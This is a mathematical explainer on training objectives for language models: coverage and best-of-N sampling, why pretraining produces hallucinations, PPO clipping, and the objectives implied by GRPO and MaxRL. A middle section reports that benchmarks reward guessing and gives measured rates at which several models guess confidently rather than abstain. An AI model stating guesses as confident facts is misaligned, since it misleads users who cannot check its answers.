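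$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi$ is a reference, such as an expert who answers well. The profile is the share of the reference's answers that are at least $N$ times rarer under the model, so a lower value means better coverage. For example, if the reference gives a proof a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.001, the proof is 200 times rarer under the model, so it counts toward the profile at $N = 100$ but not at $N = 1{,}000$.

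Coverage gives lower and upper bounds on how far best-of-N sampling can fall short of the reference. If an answer is at least $N$ times rarer under the model than under the reference, $N$ samples will contain it less than once on average. From this, Chen and colleagues prove that for any model and any $N \ge 2$, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. Conversely, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, $2M\log(1/\epsilon)$ samples are enough to bring the shortfall down to $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \epsilon$ on any task. For example, with $M = 50$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a $\mathrm{Cov}_{50}$ of 5%, 461 samples are enough to bring the success rate within six percentage points of the reference's.

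Training on next-token loss doesn't calculate the coverage profile, but it reduces a KL divergence that limits it. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of the training data and $r$ the ratio $\pi_D(y \mid x)/\hat\pi(y \mid x)$. The average of $\log r$ over the data is the KL divergence, and the average of $1/r$ is at most 1. The average of

$$g(r) = \log r - 1 + \frac{1}{r}$$

is therefore at most the KL divergence. This function is never negative, and it increases for $r \ge 1$. Answers with a ratio of at least $N$ thus contribute at least $\mathrm{Cov}_N \cdot g(N)$ to the average, which gives, for $N > e$,

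$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

If the KL divergence is 2 nats, at most 34% of answers are 1,000 or more times too rare.

This bound is of little use for long answers. By the chain rule, the KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so it generally grows with length. A small error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound would then require an $N$ of about $7 \times 10^{43}$ to guarantee that at most 10% of answers are too rare.

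Actual coverage can be much better, because a few answers may account for most of the divergence. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is "yes" and the rest are "no". A sample of 1,000 probably contains no "yes", in which case the model with the highest likelihood gives "yes" a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.0001 for every $N$.

Chen and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. If a model gives an answer $1/N$ of its true probability and that answer appears in the training data, the model's log-likelihood on that example is $\log N$ nats lower than the true distribution's. A model that did this on many training examples couldn't have the highest likelihood. They conclude that next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the KL divergence is large, and they call this the *coverage principle*. When they trained small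 transformers to find routes through graphs, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the route, but coverage didn't depend on the length.

### Lower loss with worse coverage

In another graph experiment by Chen and colleagues, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage got worse. Each graph had ten layers, and at two of them the route could continue through either an even-numbered or an odd-numbered node. In 90% of the graphs in the training data, one rule determined which node the route took, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. The model could in principle have inferred the rule from the numbers on half the nodes, but this was too difficult to learn during fine-tuning.

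A simplified calculation shows why a lower loss can be harmful here. Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart and divides its probability between the two routes:

| Probability of common / rare route | KL divergence | $\mathrm{Cov}_5$ | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |

A 0.9 to 0.1 division minimizes the loss, and it is better for someone who takes one answer but worse for someone who can check eight. In the experiment, the model had its best coverage partway through training, when it fitted both kinds of graph about equally well. Further training lowered the KL divergence at the expense of its fit to the less common kind. For large $N$, coverage also predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did. The task was designed to produce this conflict, so it doesn't show how often the conflict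 occurs in practice. However, Feng Chen, Allan Raventós and others had already seen pass@N scores fall as training continued.

Chen and colleagues also propose a way to choose among checkpoints. For each pair, they count how often one checkpoint assigns a held-out answer at least $N$ times the probability the other does. They then choose the checkpoint with the best worst-case result against any other checkpoint. In the graph experiment, this method selected checkpoints with a higher pass@N than choosing by lowest KL divergence did.

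All of this assumes that the training data already contain good answers. If the data distribution gives a correct answer 10% of the time, and $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10}$ relative to the data is 1%, the error on the task can be as high as 10%. If the data never contain a correct answer, a model that imitates them perfectly won't produce one either. The theory also assumes that the model class contains the true distribution of the data, and that users ask the kinds of questions that appear in training.

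Good coverage after pretraining may not last through reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-N always samples from the original model, while reinforcement learning samples from a model that changes as it learns. The model may therefore stop producing the rare correct answers it was supposed to learn from.

### Falsehoods from true text

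Coverage is of little benefit to someone who asks a factual question once and can't check the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining leads models to state falsehoods even if every statement in the training text is true. Suppose the text gives many people's birthdays but not a certain librarian's. Sentences that begin "The librarian was born on" continue with a date, and the forecast with the lowest expected loss gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. A model that samples from this forecast names a wrong date 364 times out of 365. Its probabilities are calibrated, but it words the answer as confidently as it would a birthday that was in the training text.

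To generalize this, Kalai and colleagues use the language model as a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They test it on an equal mixture of true text and random errors, and call the share that it misclassifies $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

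$$\hat p(E) \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so a model whose classifier accepts many errors also generates many. If the classifier instead rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability. The missing probability must go to other statements, and most of it goes to errors if these far outnumber the valid statements, as wrong birthdays outnumber correct ones.

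The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their frequency in the text. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down could lower the model's cross-entropy. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ and loss would be large.

A pretrained model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning follows a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new.

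These errors come from limited data, not from the minimum of the loss. If the training text had no errors, a model that matched its distribution exactly would state no falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues note that this would take a prohibitive amount of data. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

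### Points for guessing

Further training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing never scores lower on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

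They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs nine points. This is the rule that the spam filter used for blocking a message, with $\lambda = t/(1-t)$.

Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. But at maximum effort, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October 2026, the same firm had measured rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can evidently achieve low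 rates even while most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues show which behavior earns the most points, but not how much benchmark grading affects what developers train.

The choice of grading can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 55% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first model has higher accuracy. But if each wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, the first model scores 36.4 points per hundred questions and the second scores 53.2.

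## PPO's clipped objective and expected return

Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn more reward, which can be points for right and wrong answers. PPO (Schulman et al.) does this with a surrogate for the expected return $J(\theta)$. It builds a new surrogate from each new batch of samples, whereas cross-entropy stays the same function throughout training.

### The policy gradient

Let $\tau$ be a complete run of the policy, $R(\tau)$ its total reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability. The expected return is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all runs. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, its gradient is

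$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The second step works because $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and only the policy's depend on $\theta$. The result is the *policy gradient*. The reward enters only as a number that multiplies a gradient, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. It can be a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

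Estimates of this gradient are noisy. If one action earns 10 and another earns 11, every sample raises the probability of the action taken, and only the average over many samples favors the better one. Programs therefore compare each action with what the policy would normally earn. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ the expected future reward before the policy has chosen an action. The *advantage* is

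$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If the policy takes the two actions equally often, their advantages are $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Putting the advantage in place of the total reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

### A surrogate from old samples

This formula needs samples from the current policy, so the samples are out of date after one update. One can correct for this exactly by multiplying the ratios of new to old probability for every action in a run, but the product varies enormously. If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000.

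A cheaper approximation comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that a new policy's gain in return is the sum of the old policy's advantages over the situations and actions that the new policy meets. Estimating this sum would still mean running the new policy. They therefore also considered the average over situations that the old policy meets, which they called the policy advantage. With the ratio

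$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

one can estimate it entirely from old samples:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t(\theta)\,A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

At the old parameters, the gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}} = \nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so the gradient of $L_{\text{old}}$ equals the policy gradient. The two gradients can differ at other parameters because $L_{\text{old}}$ weights each state by how often the old policy visited it.

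Suppose a model writes two letters, each an A with probability $p$ and otherwise a B, and earns a reward of 1 only for AB. Its expected return is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. Let the old policy have $p = 0.25$, and write $d = p - 0.25$ for the change. Then

$$L_{\text{old}} = 0.5\,d, \qquad J - J_{\text{old}} = 0.5\,d - d^2$$

The slopes are equal only at $d = 0$. The surrogate is highest at $p = 1$, where the model always writes AA and its expected return is zero. The surrogate weights the second letter as if the first were an A only a quarter of the time, so it understates how much writing another A reduces the return.

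### How far to trust it

The error in the example is $d^2$, so halving the step cuts the error to a quarter. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact error for answers of any length and bound it:

$$J(\theta) - J(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

Here $T$ is the maximum number of tokens and $\xi$ is the largest possible size of the reward. $D$ is the largest *total variation* distance between the old and new next-token probabilities, over all situations. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

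For the two letters, the right-hand side is $0.5d - 4d^2$. It is largest at $d = 0.0625$, and moving there is certain to raise the return. If the program then builds a new bound at $p = 0.3125$ and repeats this, each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.5. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved the same kind of guarantee with KL divergence in the penalty. Each round maximizes a function that equals the return at the current policy and lies on or below it everywhere else, so the return cannot fall.

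The guarantee has little practical use for long answers. With 1,000 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and a change of 0.001 in total variation, the penalty is about 2, which is more than the model could gain. Schulman, Levine and their coauthors also noted that the penalty from their theory would make steps very small. Their method, TRPO, instead maximizes $L_{\text{old}}$ subject to a limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. The policies within the limit form a *trust region*.

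A more accurate approximation would still need such a limit. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) adds higher-order terms to the surrogate, but warns that with any fixed number of terms, optimizing it without a constraint diverges from optimizing the return as the new and old policies become less similar.

### The clipped objective

TRPO's constraint takes a lot of computation and is complicated to implement. PPO changes the objective instead, so that ordinary gradient steps are enough:

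$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

$\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. With the common choice of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the gradient for a single sample is:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
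|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | $\hat A_t\nabla\rho_t$ | $\hat A_t\nabla\rho_t$ | 0 |
| Negative advantage | 0 | $\hat A_t\nabla\rho_t$ | $\hat A_t\nabla\rho_t$ |

The gradient is zero only when the policy has already moved past the clipping range in the direction the advantage favors. If an action with negative advantage has become 1.5 times as likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient lowers the probability again. Without the minimum, this sample would have no gradient either. Wang, He and colleagues tried that version and found that it performed extremely badly (*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2019).

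Schulman and colleagues compared surrogates on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped objective with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was $-0.39$, because on one task training produced a policy much worse than the random one.

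### Two actions, four rounds

A simple example has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. If the policy takes the first with probability $p$, its expected return is $p$. Starting from $p = 0.5$, the advantages are $0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the ratios are $2p$ and $2(1-p)$. For $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6, the clipped objective is $p - 0.5$, which equals the gain in expected return. At $p = 0.6$, the ratios reach the clipping limits of 1.2 and 0.8. Above that, the objective stays at 0.1, while the expected return keeps rising to 1.

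Gradient ascent therefore stops at 0.6, give or take a small overshoot. The program then draws new samples, calculates new advantages and starts again with 0.6 as the old probability:

| Round | Old $p$ | Advantages | Nearest maximum | Objective there | Gain in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4, −0.6 | 0.72 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28, −0.72 | 0.864 | 0.081 | 0.144 |
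| 4 | 0.864 | 0.136, −0.864 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.136 |

In the first three rounds, a whole interval of policies maximizes the surrogate, while only $p = 1$ maximizes the return. In the fourth, $p = 1$ is the only maximizer of both, but only because the old policy is now so close to it that clipping no longer takes effect before $p$ reaches 1. Training reaches the best policy because the program keeps replacing the surrogate.

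Cross-entropy is a *global* surrogate, a fixed function whose minimizer also minimizes the error rate if the model is unrestricted. PPO's surrogate is *local* because it approximates the return only near the policy that produced that round's samples. The relevant tests for PPO are whether each round raises the return and where the sequence of rounds ends. Bayes consistency doesn't apply because it concerns the minimum of a fixed loss.

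The sequence doesn't always end at the best policy. Kakade and Langford describe a corridor of 50 states with the goal at the right end, where two of the three actions lead left. A policy that chooses actions at random takes about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, every reward is zero, so any sensible estimate of the gradient is also zero, although the surrogate still has the correct gradient in expectation.

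### Why the loss value does not measure progress

Someone who trains a classifier can watch the cross-entropy fall. The value of PPO's objective gives no such information. At the start of a round every ratio is 1, so the objective equals the average advantage. Under the policy's own probabilities, advantages average to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - V(s) = 0$$

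The objective therefore starts each round near zero, whether the policy's return is 0.5 or 0.99. Many programs subtract the mean from the estimated advantages in each batch, which makes the starting value exactly zero. The objective rises within a round, but the size of the rise doesn't measure the gain in return. In the table, the objective's highest value fell from 0.100 to 0.081 over the first three rounds, while the gain in return rose from 0.100 to 0.144.

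When one network both chooses actions and estimates $V$, the displayed loss combines the clipped objective with the squared error of those estimates, and often with a bonus for keeping the policy random. Practitioners therefore judge progress by the average reward on new runs.

### Many surrogates with the same first step

Only PPO's first update on each batch follows the policy gradient in expectation. Later updates on that batch are biased with respect to the return, as Markowitz and Staley (2023) point out in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*. They replaced $\rho_t$ with $\log\pi_\theta$ and clipped it at the same limits. The first update is identical to PPO's, but later updates take smaller steps toward good actions and larger steps away from bad ones than PPO's do. On simulated robots, the new objective led to better learning than PPO. Its policies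 also remained more random, which Markowitz and Staley suggest helped them avoid settling too early on a mediocre strategy.

Many functions have the same gradient as the expected return at the current policy, so a matching gradient there isn't enough to determine which of them trains the policy best over several updates.

### What early experiments found

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how well the surrogate matches the return. They took policies from different stages of training on a simulated humanoid robot, moved the parameters along the update direction, and compared the surrogate with the true reward. Early in training the two rose together, but later, steps that increased the surrogate often lowered the true reward.

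Using far more samples largely removed the disagreement between the surrogate and the expected return for TRPO, so noise was probably the main cause there, but the disagreement remained for PPO. This is compatible with the mathematics, which guarantees an improvement only for a small enough step along an exact gradient. PPO's step is the sum of many updates on one batch. With the usual 2,000 or so samples, the estimated gradients also correlated poorly with the true gradient, and sometimes not at all, yet the robots kept improving.

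PPO's success may come largely from implementation choices rather than its objective. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) attributes most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO to "code-level optimizations", details that appear only in the code or that papers mention in passing. In the 2018 experiments, for instance, the PPO program rescaled and capped the rewards and the TRPO program did not. Capping rewards can also change which policy earns the most, so it can alter the target as well as the surrogate.

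Clipping also does not keep the ratios within the limits. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. A sample outside the limits has no gradient of its own, but the other samples change the same parameters and can push its ratio further out. For 25% to 45% of the samples, depending on the task, the overall gradient pointed in a direction that would push the ratio further out.

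The policy can change drastically even if the sampled action's ratio stays within the limits. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an update changes them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the sampled action was the first, its ratio is still 1, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\|\pi_\theta)$ is infinite. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Simple Policy Optimization* that this is an extreme case with a single sample. Over many samples, the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ is twice the total variation distance, which gives clipping some justification.

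Xie and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty:

$$\rho_t\,\hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}\,(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

When a sample's ratio goes past the limit, the gradient now pulls it back. In the first round of the two-action example, this objective has a single maximum at $p = 0.6$ and falls to $-0.75$ at $p = 1$, so the best policy, which maximized the clipped objective, does not maximize this one. This is an improvement for a local surrogate because it keeps the next policy close to the samples. In experiments, the penalty kept the ratios within the limits better than clipping did and made very deep networks easier to train.

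### Clipping in language-model training

A language model chooses among a very large number of tokens, most of them improbable. Qi and colleagues argue that this makes the ratio a poor measure of how much the policy has changed:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Outside the limits of 0.8 and 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Yes |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |

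If clipping held the ratio to 1.2, the rare token's probability would take 26 rounds to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01. Yet this is a much smaller change in probability than the second one, which clipping allows in a single round.

To test whether this slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, a variant of PPO that estimates advantages by comparing several answers to the same question. Most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15. Removing both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little, while removing only the lower one sped up learning at first, but performance dropped later as the model's answers became less varied.

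Removing the limits for all tokens is not safe either. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable training method should eventually get the model to solve all of them. Methods with no limit collapsed, even at very low learning rates. One of these was CISPO, which caps the weight on a token but never sets its gradient to zero.

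The trouble arises partly because many systems generate answers with one program and calculate gradients with another. Numerical differences between the programs produce slightly different token probabilities from the same parameters, so ratios can differ from 1 before the first update. In these experiments, the discrepancy grew until training failed. It also grew when the ratio compared the new policy with probabilities recalculated by the training program instead of those used to generate the answers.

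At most 0.5% of all updates caused the collapse. These updates were on answers with a negative advantage, and they lowered a token's probability further after it had already fallen by 0.5 or more. Blocking them prevented the collapse, but using a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5 did not.

Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, keeps PPO's rule about direction but replaces the test of the ratio with a test of how much probability has moved. In five larger experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on competition mathematics than GRPO with a raised upper limit. These results support Kakade and Langford's original reasoning more than they support clipping, because the surrogate's error depends on how far the whole distribution has moved.

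*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic penalty to language models. It compares the penalty with GRPO's clipping on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, varying how many times training reuses each batch of answers. With clipping, training became unstable at about eight uses per batch and in most settings had collapsed completely by 16. With the penalty, models learned more slowly at first but training stayed stable for longer, and final accuracy on reasoning problems was similar.

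If developers generate new answers before every update and use each batch only once, the choice between the clip and the penalty makes no difference. Every ratio is then 1, so neither one affects the gradient, and both methods follow the plain policy gradient. The implied objective still depends on how the program turns rewards into advantages.

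## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: one reward, several objectives

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, the expected return on a question is the *pass rate* $p$, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. But most training programs rescale the rewards of several answers to the same question, usually to make the updates less noisy, and this can change which function of $p$ the training maximizes.

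### The weight on each question

Davis and Recht describe a procedure that covers several popular methods. The program picks a question $x$, samples $M$ answers, gives each answer $y_i$ a weight $Z_i$ based on the rewards, and updates the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} Z_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Suppose each answer's weight depends only on whether it is correct and how many of the other answers are correct. Davis and Recht prove that the average update on a question is then the gradient of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the question's pass rate and $h$ is some function. By the chain rule, this gradient is $h'(p)\nabla p$, so training weights the question by $h'(p)$. The implied objective is the average of $h(p)$ over all questions.

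REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, weights each sampled answer by its reward. Its average update is $\nabla p$, so it maximizes the average pass rate and gives every question a weight of 1.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct ones. If $C$ is the set of correct answers, then

$$\nabla\log p = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y\in C\big]$$

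The average over correct answers therefore estimates the gradient of $\log p$, which weights each question by $1/p$. The estimate is approximate because the program skips a question when none of the $M$ answers is correct.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. A reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so for large groups the average update is

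$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

The three objectives weight questions very differently:

| Pass rate | $p$ (REINFORCE) | $\log p$ (rejection sampling) | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 10 |

Suppose an update could add one percentage point to the pass rate of one of two questions, whose current pass rates are 0.01 and 0.9. Under REINFORCE, the two gains count equally. If the objective is the logarithm of the pass rate, the gain on the harder question counts 90 times as much, and under GRPO's objective it counts three times as much. GRPO also gives the same weight to a question the model almost always gets right as to one it almost always gets wrong.

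A large weight does not always produce a large update, because $\nabla p$ is small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. For example, if $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ for a single score $s$, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying this slope by each objective's weight gives a gradient with respect to $s$ of $p(1-p)$ for REINFORCE, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $1-p$ for the logarithm. At a pass rate of 0.01, these are about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.99. The logarithm's weight of 100 therefore offsets the small slope, while REINFORCE barely changes the score on hard questions.

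### Which kinds of variance reduction are harmless

Subtracting a baseline, as PPO does when it uses advantages, doesn't have to change the objective, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own answers. RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, subtracts the mean reward of the *other* answers in the group and still follows $\nabla p$ on average.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, because the divisor depends on $p$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) also derives the arcsine objective, which it calls a "surrogate reward", and points out that GRPO's update is a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward.

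Thrampoulidis and colleagues also show how to derive the weights from an objective $h(p)$. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in a group, multiplying GRPO's advantages by $h'(\hat p)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ gives a method that approximately maximizes $h(p)$. This helps explain the common practice of multiplying GRPO's updates by $1-\hat p$ to focus on hard questions. The weight at $p = 0.9$ drops from 3.3 to 0.33, while the weight at $p = 0.01$ stays close to 10. The new objective is $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Its second term is largest at $p = 0.5$, so they interpret it as a regularizer that keeps the model from concentrating entirely on the answers it already knows to be correct.

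The arcsine describes GRPO only when groups are large. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that small groups add noise, and that programs typically skip a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives these weights when $M = 16$:

| Pass rate | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

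With 16 answers per question, GRPO weights the hard question only 1.3 times as heavily as the easy one. At a pass rate of 0.0001, no choice of weights helps much, because only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers contains a correct one.

### Likelihood as the goal

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that $\log p$, the negative of the cross-entropy, is the right objective and expected reward an approximation to it. In their view, developers use expected reward for reasoning problems only because they can't differentiate through the sampled reasoning. The argument rests on a series:

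$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is one minus pass@$k$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla\log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac12\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac13\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

Since pass@1 is just $p$, REINFORCE follows the first term and omits the rest.

Their method, MaxRL, averages over the correct answers in a group, as rejection sampling does. At least one of $M$ answers is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^M$, and in that case the average update is $\nabla p/p$. The weight on a question is therefore

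$$\frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p} = \sum_{k=1}^{M}(1-p)^{k-1}$$

which is exactly what the first $M$ terms of the series give. At a pass rate of 0.01, the weight is 1 with a single sample, 14.9 with 16 samples and 72 with 128. With REINFORCE, drawing more samples only makes the estimate less noisy. With MaxRL, it also brings the objective closer to $\log p$. *RL2ML* (2026) develops further methods with this exact match between the number of samples and the objective.

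In code, MaxRL differs from GRPO in one line, where it divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The practical version of MaxRL also subtracts the mean reward and skips groups with no correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues prove that this removes the last term of the series, so 16 samples give 15 terms. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) derives a setting in which subtracting the group's mean removes the pass@1 term instead.

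Classification theory usually treats cross-entropy as the surrogate and accuracy as the target. Tajwar and colleagues do the reverse, treating the average pass rate, which is the expected accuracy of a sampled answer, as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the target. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function $h(p)$ of the pass rate to $p$ itself. They add that $\log p$ cannot naturally be interpreted as a likelihood in the usual statistical sense unless a question has only one correct answer. Cross-entropy can recover true probabilities, but this does not help here, because the checker always accepts the same answers and the best pass rate is 1 under either objective.

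The two objectives suit different goals. The average of $\log p$ is highest for the model most likely to get every question right with one attempt at each. Suppose model A has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01 on two questions, and model B has 0.45 on both. A has the higher average pass rate, 0.455 against 0.45, so it is slightly better for someone who will ask one of the two at random. But B gets both right 20% of the time, and A only 0.9% of the time.

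### Experiments with the logarithm

Tajwar and colleagues first trained an image classifier on ImageNet from scratch by sampling labels and rewarding correct ones, which let them compare each method with cross-entropy training. The network's pass rate was about 0.1% before training and still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps of REINFORCE. That fits the calculation for a single score, in which REINFORCE's gradient at $p = 0.001$ is a thousandth of the logarithm's. With at least 1,024 samples per image, MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training. GRPO improved with more samples but remained worse. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports the same ranking of REINFORCE, GRPO and cross-entropy in its own ImageNet test.

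They then trained a 3-million-parameter model to find its way through mazes, and a 360-million-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Task | Metric | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | pass@1 | 39.6% | 84.4% |
| Mazes | pass@256 | 43.0% | 94.3% |
| GSM8K | pass@1 | 29.3% | 33.2% |
| GSM8K | pass@1024 | 48.8% | 83.4% |

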